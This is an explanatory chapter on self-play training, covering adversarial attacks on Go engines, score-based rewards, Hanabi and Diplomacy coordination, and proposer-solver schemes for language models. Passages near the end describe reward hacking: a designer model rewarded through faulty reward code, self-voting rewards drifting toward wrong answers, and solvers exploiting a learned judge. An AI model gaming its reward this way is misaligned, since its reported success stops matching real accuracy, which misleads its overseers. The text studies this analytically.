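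Other programs that learned by similar methods have the same weakness. People have used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. Without further training, the adversary itself won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though its search was predicting KataGo's moves instead of theirs.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's self-play so that a small share of games, at first 0.08%, started from positions with a ring under attack. By May 2023, KataGo with only 32 simulations per move won all 50 test games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further. It used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games against the repaired KataGo, which was running 4,096 simulations per move.

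Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One of these was an arms race. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, a design that can connect distant parts of the board directly, and trained it by self-play from the beginning. These are some of the results:

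| Defence | New attack | Defender's simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Long ring, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
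| Transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence made attacks harder. The new adversary that won 81% of games at 512 simulations won only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board* reports that the retrained ring attack on the December 2023 version also became less successful, falling from 65% to 27%, when KataGo used 65,536 simulations. But none of the defences blocked every new attack, and training the attackers often took much less computation than training the defenders. The adversary that won 81% needed less than 5% as much.

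In the arms race, each version of KataGo learned to beat all the adversaries it had met, then lost to the next one, which used another variation of the ring. A human player would find these variations about equally easy to handle. KataGo seems to have learned separate defences rather than the general idea that a ring can die. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them, which limited how many variations the defender could train against. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of finding attacks might allow training against a much larger collection.

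In the "gift" attack, which doesn't involve rings, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one in return, but the ban on repeating a position makes the recapture illegal. Wu examined the network's output and found that it did not account for the repetition rule in these positions. The rule almost never matters when this shape appears in normal games. As with the rings, KataGo appears to have learned a shortcut that works so often in self-play that exceptions rarely come up.

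The transformer experiment ruled out the small pattern detectors in convolutional networks, which many people had blamed. Tseng and colleagues then named self-play as a likely remaining cause, because an opponent with identical habits gives a program little reason to explore. Later evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond self-play. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. In tests based on 24 of the adversary's games, the convolutional network was vulnerable to the attack 70% of the time. Rings are rare in human games too, so a lack of examples could explain both failures. A network that alternated convolutional and transformer layers reduced the figure to 24%, but Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against it, and earlier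 defences had also seemed to work until they were tested that way.

Methods from other games might make a program less predictable to an attacker. One is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which keeps a population of players, calculates the equilibrium mixture among them, trains a new player to beat that mixture and adds it to the population. Nobody has yet shown that this can protect a top Go program, and results elsewhere are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a two-player test in which programs trained with a league or with PSRO were harder to exploit than one trained without a second learner. However, an opponent trained specifically against each program still learned to win more than half of its games.

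## What a bare win or loss leaves out

A program plays different games against different opponents, but each game still ends in +1 or −1. In Go, a fifty-point win earns the same +1 as a half-point win, so a program that learns only from results receives no signal favoring the larger win.

Go players noticed that when AlphaGo was safely ahead, it often played endgame moves that lost points, and that it won many games by a small margin. In *SAI*, a paper on a program for 7×7 Go, Morandin, Amato and colleagues list further problems. AlphaGo and its successors trained with a fixed komi of 7.5, but many professional games use 6.5. If Black finishes 7 points ahead on the board, Black wins with a komi of 6.5 but loses with 7.5. The programs also played badly in handicap games. White starts so far behind that nearly every move seems to lose, and the estimated chances of winning are too similar to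 show which move is best.

### Rewarding the margin instead

The obvious remedy is to use the final margin as the reward. Suppose a program has to choose between two moves:

| Move | Possible results | Average outcome | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95%: win by 2; 5%: lose by 5 | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 1.9 − 0.25 = 1.65 |
| B | 85%: win by 20; 15%: lose by 5 | 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 | 17 − 0.75 = 16.25 |

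A program that maximises its average outcome plays A. One that maximises its average margin plays B and loses three times as often.

Perfect players would never face this conflict. Go involves no chance, so every position has one exact margin when both sides play for the best score. If any move wins, the move with the largest margin also wins. The percentages in the table come from the program's uncertainty about how the game will continue.

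Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues (2022) argue in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* that when a program can only approximate the value of a position, a game without chance behaves like a game with chance. The best policy for winning then depends on who is ahead, because the leading player should avoid uncertainty and the trailing player should seek it.

If the final margin follows a normal distribution, a player who expects to win by 5 points with a standard deviation of 5 has an 84% chance of winning. A quiet move that gives up 2 of those points but cuts the standard deviation to 2 raises that chance to 93%. A player who expects to lose by 5, with the same standard deviation, has a 16% chance. A risky move that loses another point on average but raises the standard deviation to 12 improves that to 31%. Both moves lower the average margin, so a program that maximises it would reject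 them.

The mathematics magazine Chalkdust describes a game in which a player chooses how many coins to flip, gaining a point for each head and losing one for each tail. The expected change in score is always zero, so a program that maximised its average score would have no preference between flipping every coin and flipping none. To win, however, a player should gamble heavily when behind and stop flipping once the score reaches 6. This strategy usually leads to a narrow victory or a heavy defeat.

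Go programmers had long believed that training a program on the margin of victory didn't work. Pasqualini and colleagues tested this by training a version of Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, to predict the score difference on a 9×9 board. They compared it with SAI, which had learned from wins and losses through the same training process. The program trained on scores learned to play properly but stopped improving too early. Switching to a larger network after 900,000 games of self-play brought no real gain over the next 400,000.

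The program trained on scores was rated about 1,500 Elo points below the other, so it should win about one game in 5,600. A strong amateur who studied its games found, as the theory predicts, that it could not sacrifice points to improve its chance of winning. Some of the gap may instead be because SAI also trained with many different values of komi.

### SAI's answer for every komi

SAI keeps winning as the goal but learns how the chance of winning would change if a player had extra points. For each position, its network estimates two numbers, α and β, and the chance that the player to move wins with x bonus points is

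1 / (1 + e^(−β(α + k + x)))

Here α is the expected lead on the board, and k is the komi, positive for White and negative for Black. The number β measures how settled the game is. If Black leads by 10 points on the board and the komi is 7.5, the net lead is 2.5. With β = 1, Black's chance of winning is 92%, but with β = 0.2, when much could still change, it is 62%.

The formula also shows why a program gives away points when it is far ahead. Suppose β is 0.5 and the player leads by 20 points. A mistake that costs 5 points lowers the chance of winning from 99.995% to 99.945%, which is far too small a change for a network to estimate reliably. If 20 points are subtracted from the player's lead, the same mistake lowers the chance from 50% to 8%. SAI can therefore choose its moves by averaging the chance of winning over a range of imaginary bonuses or penalties that bring the game closer to even.

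One game result can't determine both α and β, because many pairs of values give the same chance of winning at a single komi. SAI's designers solved this by branching. During training, the program sometimes returned to a position from a finished game, changed the komi so that the network gave each side an equal chance of winning, and played on from there. The network was trained only on wins and losses, but on the 7×7 board its estimates for nearly finished games were typically within half a point of the true margin. The designers could not get this accuracy without branching.

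In *SAI* (2019), Morandin, Amato and colleagues tested how pursuing a high score affected a program's chance of winning at 9×9 Go. With ordinary settings, strong versions of SAI playing Black against themselves won 30% of games, by an average of 11.1 points. (The researchers estimated the fair komi at 7, so the actual komi of 7.5 favoured White.) When Black pursued points throughout the game, it won fewer than 1% of games. When it did so only in positions where it gave itself more than a 70% chance of winning, it won 28.7% of games, by an average of 17 points. Pursuing points therefore did little harm when the program was already likely to win, but greatly reduced its chances in positions where it needed to take risks to win.

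In another test, Leela Zero and a point-seeking version of SAI each played 200 games as White against the same weaker network. Leela Zero won all 200 and SAI won 194. Two strong amateurs then judged 20 wins from each program without knowing which program had won. Leela Zero had won by an average of 6.3 points and SAI by 16.0. The judges found no inferior moves by the winner in 55% of Leela Zero's games and 90% of SAI's.

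A narrow win can also understate how much stronger one player is. In 2019 SAI, with its ordinary settings, beat Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of professional strength, by 2.5 points. It then won after giving up 2 points of komi, and again after giving up 4. When it gave up 6 points, it lost as White but won as Black.

### KataGo's small bonus for points

David Wu wanted KataGo to help people analyse their games and to play well with handicaps, so he added a small reward for points to the reward for winning. If x is the final margin, KataGo's search tries to maximise the average of

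sign(x) + c · (2/π) arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, b is the width of the board, and x₀ is the margin the network predicts at the start of the search. The constant c was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. The arctangent flattens out, so the second term stays between −c and +c. With x₀ = 10 on a full-size board, winning by 15 instead of 10 adds about 0.07, while winning by 60 adds only 0.31. Losing instead of winning lowers the first term by 2.

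Applying this formula to the earlier example, with x₀ = 2 and c = 0.4, gives move A a value of 0.90 and move B a value of 0.85. KataGo would therefore choose A, the safer move, but the gap between the two values is smaller than it would be for a program that scored only the outcome. If B's chance of winning were above about 87%, KataGo would choose B, losing slightly more often in exchange for 18 extra points in most games. Unlike potential-based reward shaping, the bonus slightly changes which policy is best.

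*Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) calls KataGo's bonus an ad hoc curve that Wu tuned by hand, though it says the curve works well. It proposes ranking outcomes instead, so that designers don't have to decide how many points are worth a given chance of winning.

### Learning who owns each point

KataGo has a second use for the score that doesn't affect the program's goal. During training, the network also predicts who will own each point of the board at the end of the game and what the final margin will be. These extra predictions, called auxiliary targets, share most of the network with the policy and the value, so what the network learns from them can improve both.

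The idea resembles the 1994 Go network's separate output for each point. The team behind CGI had used similar targets with recorded games, and Wu believed that KataGo was the first program to publicly apply them to AlphaZero-style self-play.

Suppose Black loses a game because a group in one corner dies, and the network had expected the group to live. The result alone shows that the network's estimate was too high, but the final ownership of the points also shows which part of the board it misjudged. If the network gave Black a 90% chance of owning each of 200 points, and Black ends up with all but the 20 in that corner, the training loss is −ln 0.9 = 0.11 for each point it got right and −ln 0.1 = 2.30 for each point it got wrong. The correction is concentrated on the corner, so the network should need fewer games to learn what went wrong there.

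A full-size board provides 361 of these corrections, and KataGo divides their total weight by 361 so that they don't overwhelm the other targets. The corrections aren't independent, because the stones of a connected group live or die together, but a game often has several separate fights to learn from.

To predict the margin, the network assigns a probability to every possible value. One part of the loss rewards it for giving the true margin a high probability, and another rewards it for being close. If the true margin is 3.5 points, the first part penalises a network that is certain of 4.5 as much as one that is certain of 23.5, but the second part penalises the larger error 20 times as much.

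These targets require a finished board, so KataGo does not resign during self-play. When one side's estimated chance of winning has been below 5% for five turns in a row, the program uses shorter searches to finish the game and records fewer of its positions.

The ownership estimates are also useful to people. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses them to map who controls each part of the board, on a scale from −1 for White to +1 for Black. Leela Zero has no ownership output, so the researchers played each position out 200 times and averaged the final boards to get comparable estimates.

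Ownership targets did not protect KataGo from the ring attack, probably because a weak ring that neither copy attacks in self-play is still on the board when the game ends.

### How much the extra targets saved

Wu measured the effect of KataGo's improvements by removing them one at a time and training for about two days. The last column estimates how much longer the full program would have needed to train to reach the same strength without each improvement.

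| Removed from KataGo | Elo rating | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1329 | 1.00× |
| Ownership and score targets | 1139 | 1.65× |
| Layers that combine information from the whole board | 1153 | 1.60× |
| Go-specific inputs and small optimisations | 1168 | 1.55× |
| Mixture of full and quick searches | 1242 | 1.37× |
| Prediction of the opponent's next move | 1255 | 1.30× |
| Forced visits and their removal from training data | 1276 | 1.25× |

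Removing the ownership and score targets weakened the program the most. The full program should beat the version without them in about 75% of games. The targets still helped at the end of these runs, when the program was about as strong as a human professional and already judged the board well. Wu removed both at once, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered more.

The six factors multiply to about a 9-fold reduction in computation, while Wu estimated that KataGo needed about 50 times less computation than ELF OpenGo. He thought several improvements would have shown a larger effect in longer runs, and that engineering differences probably explained some of the rest. He lacked the thousands of processors needed to repeat ELF OpenGo's training for an exact comparison.

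### Later targets, and games without territory

KataGo's later targets come from the program's own searches. Its developers' notes on its methods describe training the network to predict the average of the search's estimates over roughly the next 6, 16 and 50 turns, as well as the final result. These averages are less noisy than a win or a loss but can contain the program's mistakes, the same trade-off as in temporal-difference learning. The network seems to learn slightly faster with them, though the developers do not consider their test of this rigorous.

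The six-turn prediction also lets the network estimate its own error by learning how far later searches tend to move from its first estimate. The error is usually small in calm positions and large during fights. KataGo's search now gives less weight to uncertain evaluations. Together with a change to how the search explores, this added about 50 to 75 Elo points.

Another target, added in 2023, makes fuller use of how the search divides its visits among moves. If the search gives four moves 60%, 36%, 3% and 1% of its visits, the network can do well on the usual policy target while almost ignoring the last two. The extra target takes the fourth root of each share and rescales the results, giving the four moves about 30%, 26%, 14% and 11%, with the remainder going to a few minor moves. The network then has to learn which of the less likely moves the search visited more. The developers say that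 this helps the network learn the ordinary policy much faster.

A forum thread, *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, led to a training target meant to help human users. KataGo used to display its average predicted margin, which players read as the size of the lead. But if Black has to gamble and is equally likely to win by 1 point or lose by 41, the average margin is −20 although the game is even. Wu agreed to try training the network to predict how many points would make the game even, although this would make self-play several per cent less efficient.

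Chess has no territory or final margin, but chess programs can use some of these methods. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) uses the softened policy target, citing evidence from Go that extra targets speed up training and improve the final program. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* has the network predict the policy for the next move and the number of moves left in the game, with weights of 0.15 and 0.1, compared with 1 for the result. When a game stops early, its true length is unknown, so the program leaves out the moves-left target.

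Wu suggests that, in general, if a game's result depends on smaller events, such as who owns each point, training the network to predict those events will probably help. Designers who follow this rule don't have to decide how much each event is worth, unlike OpenAI Five's designers, who had to set values for towers and gold. A poorly chosen prediction target may waste some of the network's capacity, but the program can still play purely to win because it gets no reward for making the predicted event happen.

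## Games with partners and tasks with no opponent

The guarantee that an equilibrium strategy at least breaks even does not hold in games where players have to cooperate. A program may do well with copies of itself only because they share conventions that other players don't use, so its self-play score poorly predicts how it will do with other partners.

### Private conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. They build five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in order from 1 to 5, and score a point for each card they add, up to 25. A player can use a hint to point out every card of one colour or one rank in a partner's hand. The players lose one of their three lives whenever they play a card out of order, and the game ends if they lose all three. Hints are limited, so players also rely on conventions that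 give a hint or a move extra meaning.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 Hanabi programs by the same self-play method, using four network designs and three random starting points for each. The programs averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves but only 2.52 with one another, because they had developed incompatible conventions. One program used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

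The problem also appears in a simpler game, in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play settles on one of the nine, because a program playing with a copy of itself can score the full point that way. But nothing distinguishes those nine levers from one another, so two separately trained programs will agree only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would do much better choosing the tenth lever, the only one that stands out.

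Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, trains a program with copies that may have labelled interchangeable things differently. It looks for the policy π that maximises

E_φ [J(π, φ(π))]

where J is the average score of the two partners, φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, and φ(π) is the same policy with its labels changed. In Hanabi the colours are interchangeable, so each player sees them shuffled in its own way in every training game. If one copy hints at red to mean "play your first card", its partner may see the hint as blue, and the convention fails. A hint still correctly shows which cards share a colour, so its ordinary meaning survives.

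The team also tested an auxiliary target, in which the network predicts whether each of its own cards is playable or safe to discard.

| Training method | Score with itself | Score with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, so they don't predict the large differences in the last column. Card prediction alone helped slightly more than other-play alone, probably because it made the programs more likely to act on what the hints revealed about the cards.

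Twenty members of a board game club played one game with each of two programs. They averaged 15.75 points with an other-play program and lost all three lives in 45% of games, compared with 9.15 points and 85% of games with a leading self-play program. The self-play program had averaged 20.99 points when paired with programs from other training runs of the same design, so good cooperation between separate runs did not carry over to people.

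Other-play requires designers to know which labels are interchangeable, and it does not remove all private conventions. One program trained this way used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are shuffled. Hu and colleagues also tried training a population of programs together, but these did not score well with unfamiliar partners. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) still describes Hanabi as a standard benchmark for this kind of cooperation.

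### Diplomacy among human players

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and anyone who controls 18 wins. All players move at the same time. A unit can support another player's move, but the support works only if it matches the move exactly. Rivals therefore have to coordinate, and in the "no-press" version they must do so without talking.

If nobody wins, a common scoring system gives each player a share of the points in proportion to the square of the number of centres they hold. Players with 16, 12 and 6 centres would get 59%, 33% and 8%. The shares always add up to 100%, so the game is zero-sum, but the equilibrium guarantee holds only for two-player games.

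Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play, without human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA beat top human players with an average score of 87% over 26 games. In the seven-player game, an equal share would be 14.3%. One DORA playing with six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human games, scored 11.0%, while one SearchBot playing with six DORAs scored 1.1%.

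DORA had apparently learned a way of playing that worked well with its copies but not with humanlike players. It also did poorly among copies from a different training run. One agent from the first run scored 7.5% among six from the second, and one from the second scored 3.2% among six from the first.

A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept self-play but added a penalty for departing from human play. They first trained a policy τ to imitate people. In each position, their program Diplodocus then looks for a policy π that maximises

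expected score − λ Σ π(a) ln (π(a) / τ(a))

The sum over all actions a measures how far π is from τ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If Q(a) is the expected score after action a, the best policy for fixed opponents is proportional to τ(a) e^(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose action A 90% of the time and B 10%, but B scores two percentage points more. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the program plays B 12% of the time. With λ = 0.01 it plays B 45% of the time, and with λ = 0.0001 almost always. During training, the copies used a mixture of strong and weak penalties. In the final games, Diplodocus modelled the other players with a range of penalties but used a very weak one for itself after the first turn. It therefore predicted that others would play somewhat like people and searched for strong replies.

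The team entered four programs in a tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six anonymous human players, and each program played 50 games.

| Program | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with stronger penalties | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a wider range of penalties | 26% |
| BRBot | Learning to beat the imitating policy | 23% |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% |

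The standard errors are 3 or 4 points, so both versions of Diplodocus clearly did better than DORA, but their lead over BRBot could be due to chance. The two versions ranked first and third by Elo among the 43 players with at least five games, although Bakhtin and colleagues caution that this does not prove Diplodocus is better than the best people.

One version began with networks trained on human games, then learned by ordinary self-play without the penalty for departing from human play. It scored 15% against a mixed group of programs, compared with 13% for DORA and 28–29% for Diplodocus, and it became worse at predicting human moves as training went on. AlphaStar used a similar penalty, mainly to keep useful strategies from disappearing. In Diplomacy the penalty also helps the program coordinate with people.

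### Competing with one's own recent results

Many practical problems have no other player. In bin packing, for example, a program has to fit a set of boxes into the smallest possible container. It can measure the result exactly, but it has no opponent that becomes harder to beat as the program improves.

*Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) builds a contest by comparing each attempt with the program's recent ones. In the two-dimensional version of its packing problem, the raw score is the width plus height of an ideal square, divided by that of the container the program needed. If the items have a total area of 100, the ideal square is 10 by 10. A container of 10 by 12 then scores 20/22 = 0.91, and one of 10 by 11 scores 20/21 = 0.95.

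The program keeps its last 250 scores and uses a percentile of them, such as the 75th, as a threshold. A score above the threshold counts as a win, +1, and a score below it as a loss, −1. If the threshold is 0.91, the 10-by-11 container counts as a win. Once the program has improved and the threshold has risen to 0.95, the same result is a tie. The program assigns +1 or −1 to ties at random, so that it can't keep winning by repeating its usual performance. A perfect score always counts as a win. The rest of the method resembles AlphaZero, with a tree search before each placement.

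On three-dimensional problems with 10 items, the network without search averaged 0.90 when trained with a 75th-percentile threshold and 0.81 when trained on raw scores. In two dimensions, the benefit of ranking was small, and the 75th-percentile version did slightly worse than the one without ranking.

Choosing a threshold involves the same trade-off as choosing an opponent. About a quarter of attempts count as wins when the threshold is the 75th percentile, but only a tenth do at the 90th, which leaves fewer good examples to learn from. The 75th percentile gave the best results during training, but the median usually did better on new and larger problems.

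Ranked reward can also count an excellent solution to a hard problem as a loss, because it may compare packing attempts that involve different boxes. Ordinary self-play avoids this because both opponents play the same game, so the winner's moves were probably better on the whole. Laterre and colleagues suggest having the program attempt each problem several times and comparing those attempts with each other. This made no difference in their tests, where the problems were about equally hard.

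The size of the container determines the result, and the ranking only converts that result into a win or a loss. The raw scores also make it easy to check whether the program is improving, even though its win rate stays about the same.

### One copy sets problems and another solves them

A language model can create a different kind of contest by writing problems for itself. In a proposer-solver scheme, one copy of the model writes a problem and another tries to solve it. The proposer's reward depends on how difficult the problem is for the solver, so the problems can become harder as the solver improves.

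Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used one model both to set problems and to solve them. Each problem involves a short program, an input and the resulting output. The solver sees part of this and must work out the rest, by predicting the output, finding an input that produces a given output, or writing the program itself. Python runs the code to confirm that the problem is valid and to check the answer.

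The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. For a valid problem that the solver answers correctly in a share r of its attempts, the proposer earns

1 − r, if r is between 0 and 1;

0, if r is exactly 0 or 1.

If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75. If the solver succeeds in all eight or in none, the proposer receives nothing. Without the zero for unsolved problems, the proposer could get the highest reward by setting problems that the solver never gets right. Zhao and colleagues describe the reward as favouring moderate difficulty, but the formula gives the highest reward for problems that the solver gets right only once.

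Training only on code problems raised the average scores of two 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics tests by 10.9 and 15.2 points. On mathematics and coding combined, the better model scored 1.8 points higher than earlier models trained on human-written problems. The method uses no outside problems or answers, but the models had already learned from large amounts of human text and code before this training began.

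*Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) uses a stricter check than running the program, which only shows what it does with particular inputs. The proposer writes a formal specification, an exact description of what a program must do, and the solver writes the program and any proof steps needed. Verus, a proof checker for part of the Rust programming language, accepts or rejects the result. An accepted program meets the specification for every permitted input. A correct program can still be rejected if the solver leaves out a necessary proof step, so a reward of +1 is more reliable than a reward of zero.

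Proposer-solver schemes can also work in simulated environments. In *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026), the proposer carries out a task, for example in a set of simulated apps, and saves the final state. The solver succeeds if it reaches a matching state.

Long tasks often produce no useful reward. The training method compares several attempts at the same task and learns only from differences between their rewards. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, all G attempts get the same result with probability

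p^G + (1 − p)^G

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.01 of success, a group of G = 8 attempts will all get the same result 92% of the time, nearly always because all eight fail. *Explorer-Zero* therefore also saves states along the way and gives partial credit for reaching them, which separates failed attempts that made different amounts of progress. A model with 30 billion parameters trained this way completed 59.67% of the tasks in the simulated apps, compared with 62.65% for reinforcement learning on tasks written by people.

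### Language models that play games against themselves

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary two-player games to try to teach a language model habits of reasoning that would help with other problems. One model played both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a simple negotiation game. It wrote out its reasoning before each move, and REINFORCE rewarded everything it had written according to the final result, which was decided by the rules of the game.

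The average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, rose from 34.0 to 44.5 on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. Training the same model to imitate a larger model's play in 25,000 games raised the average to only 39.7. Models that had already received more training gained less, and one that had already learned to reason from a stronger model improved from 60.4 to 61.8.

Fixed opponents worked less well than self-play. Against a model from Google, the learner's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its gains on the reasoning tests levelled off once it had found strategies that exploited that opponent. In self-play, the learner won 50% to 52% of its games against a slightly earlier version of itself throughout training. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of continued learning, but the rate would also stay near 50% if learning had stopped, so the reasoning tests are better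 evidence.

Self-play could also fail badly without a separate baseline for each side of each game. Some games favour one side, so the team's method subtracts that side's baseline from its result. If the first player usually wins 60% of games, the baseline is +0.2 for the first player and −0.2 for the second, so a win worth +1 counts as +0.8 for the first and +1.2 for the second. Without these baselines, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning. The text before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and the average on the reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. The verdicts were correct throughout, so the collapse came from noisy training.

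### How much self-play added in GameSmith

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) extended this approach to 26 new games, which a language model wrote based on the three from *SPIRAL*. As in *SPIRAL*, the game code decides who wins. The model could write the rules for legal moves and winning, but fixed code assigned the rewards and kept hidden information hidden. A different model then rewrote each game from its description, and the team rejected the game if the two versions ever gave different results. Variations in rules, board size and wording brought the collection to 336 variants.

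Training had two stages. The first was distillation, a form of supervised learning in which the smaller model learned to reproduce the reasoning and moves that a larger, stronger model, Qwen3-32B, produced while playing against itself. The second was reinforcement learning on the smaller model's own self-play. Distillation raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on 13 reasoning tests from 45.5 to 62.5, and self-play raised it to 64.9. Self-play therefore added 2.4 points, about an eighth of the total gain.

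Even the 17.0 points came mostly from the teacher, not the games. When the same teacher supplied an equal amount of reasoning about ordinary problems, the average was 60.8, only 1.7 points lower. When the smaller model learned the teacher's moves without the reasoning, its average fell to 28.8.

In the second stage, each version of a game came up only a few times, so separate running averages were unreliable. Li and colleagues instead combined the results of the current batch with a prediction based on the whole collection. For example, if four other plays of a game from the same side average +0.5 and the prediction is +0.1, the two get equal weight and the baseline is +0.3. The method also subtracts an estimate of how good each position is. The table compares this method with the baselines from *SPIRAL*, both applied after distillation.

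| Model | Before training | After distillation | Self-play, *SPIRAL* baselines | Self-play, new baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 62.7 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 72.0 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 47.9 | 47.3 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 65.4 |

Self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points with the new baseline, but made two of the models slightly worse with the older ones. Scores with the older baselines peaked early, usually within 40 training steps, then dropped and stayed well below their starting level for most of the run.

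The gains from distillation levelled off too. The average rose from 57.0 to 62.3 by about 1,000 recorded games, and further games added almost nothing. Variety helped more, as going from 4 families of games to 23 raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5 with the same number of recorded games.

Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, use self-play only to train separate programs, similar to MuZero, on board games. They turn these programs' searches into written explanations and train the language model on them. The same Qwen3-4B-Base model improved from 24.1 to 36.6 on six mathematics tests without playing against itself. They argue that a model that produces its own training data is limited by its own errors, while a specialised search program can supply moves the model could not have found.

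### When the model judges its own answers

Game rules, running code and proof checkers all produce a result that the learner cannot change by becoming more confident. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is less clear-cut because its rewards come from running code that the model itself wrote. One copy of the model writes a whole training environment as a program, including the code that assigns the rewards, and another copy learns to act in it.

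The designer copy also writes a hint, and its reward is how much better the learner does with the hint than without it. The designer earns nothing for an impossible task, because the hint doesn't help, or for a task the learner can already do. On eight tests, a model with 30 billion parameters trained this way scored 5.3 points higher on average than the best alternative with fixed environments. But if the reward code accepts a wrong answer and the hint gives that answer away, the designer is rewarded just as well. The designer therefore needs some check besides its own reward.

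Many tasks, such as writing an essay, have no rules or code that can determine whether the result is good. For these tasks, some training schemes use a language model as the judge, or reward an answer for agreeing with other answers from the model being trained. Rewarding agreement helps only when the model's mistakes differ from one attempt to the next.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If it answers five times and training rewards the majority answer, the wrong answer wins the vote 68% of the time. Training then makes that answer more likely, so it wins later votes more often, and the model's reward rises while its accuracy falls. Nothing in the training loop corrects this drift, just as Samuel's checkers program had no real results to correct its estimates.

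A separate, fixed judge can't drift in this way, but the solver can still learn to produce answers that the judge scores too highly. Zhao and colleagues give this as a reason for using Python instead of a learned judge.

*SPADE* cites two 2025 studies of these limits. It credits Chae and colleagues with the point that self-play without outside information tends to amplify a model's errors and cannot pose problems beyond what the model knows. It credits Shafayat and colleagues with the finding that substitute rewards can lead to degenerate answers and training collapse. *SPADE* and some related methods therefore base new problems on outside documents.

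Reliable checking does not guarantee useful problems either. A proof checker can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that the theorem was worth proving, so a proposer may increasingly produce pointless statements. *SPADE* describes a 2026 theorem-proving method by Bailey and colleagues that adds a second model, kept fixed during training, to score the proposer's conjectures and keep the process from collapsing.
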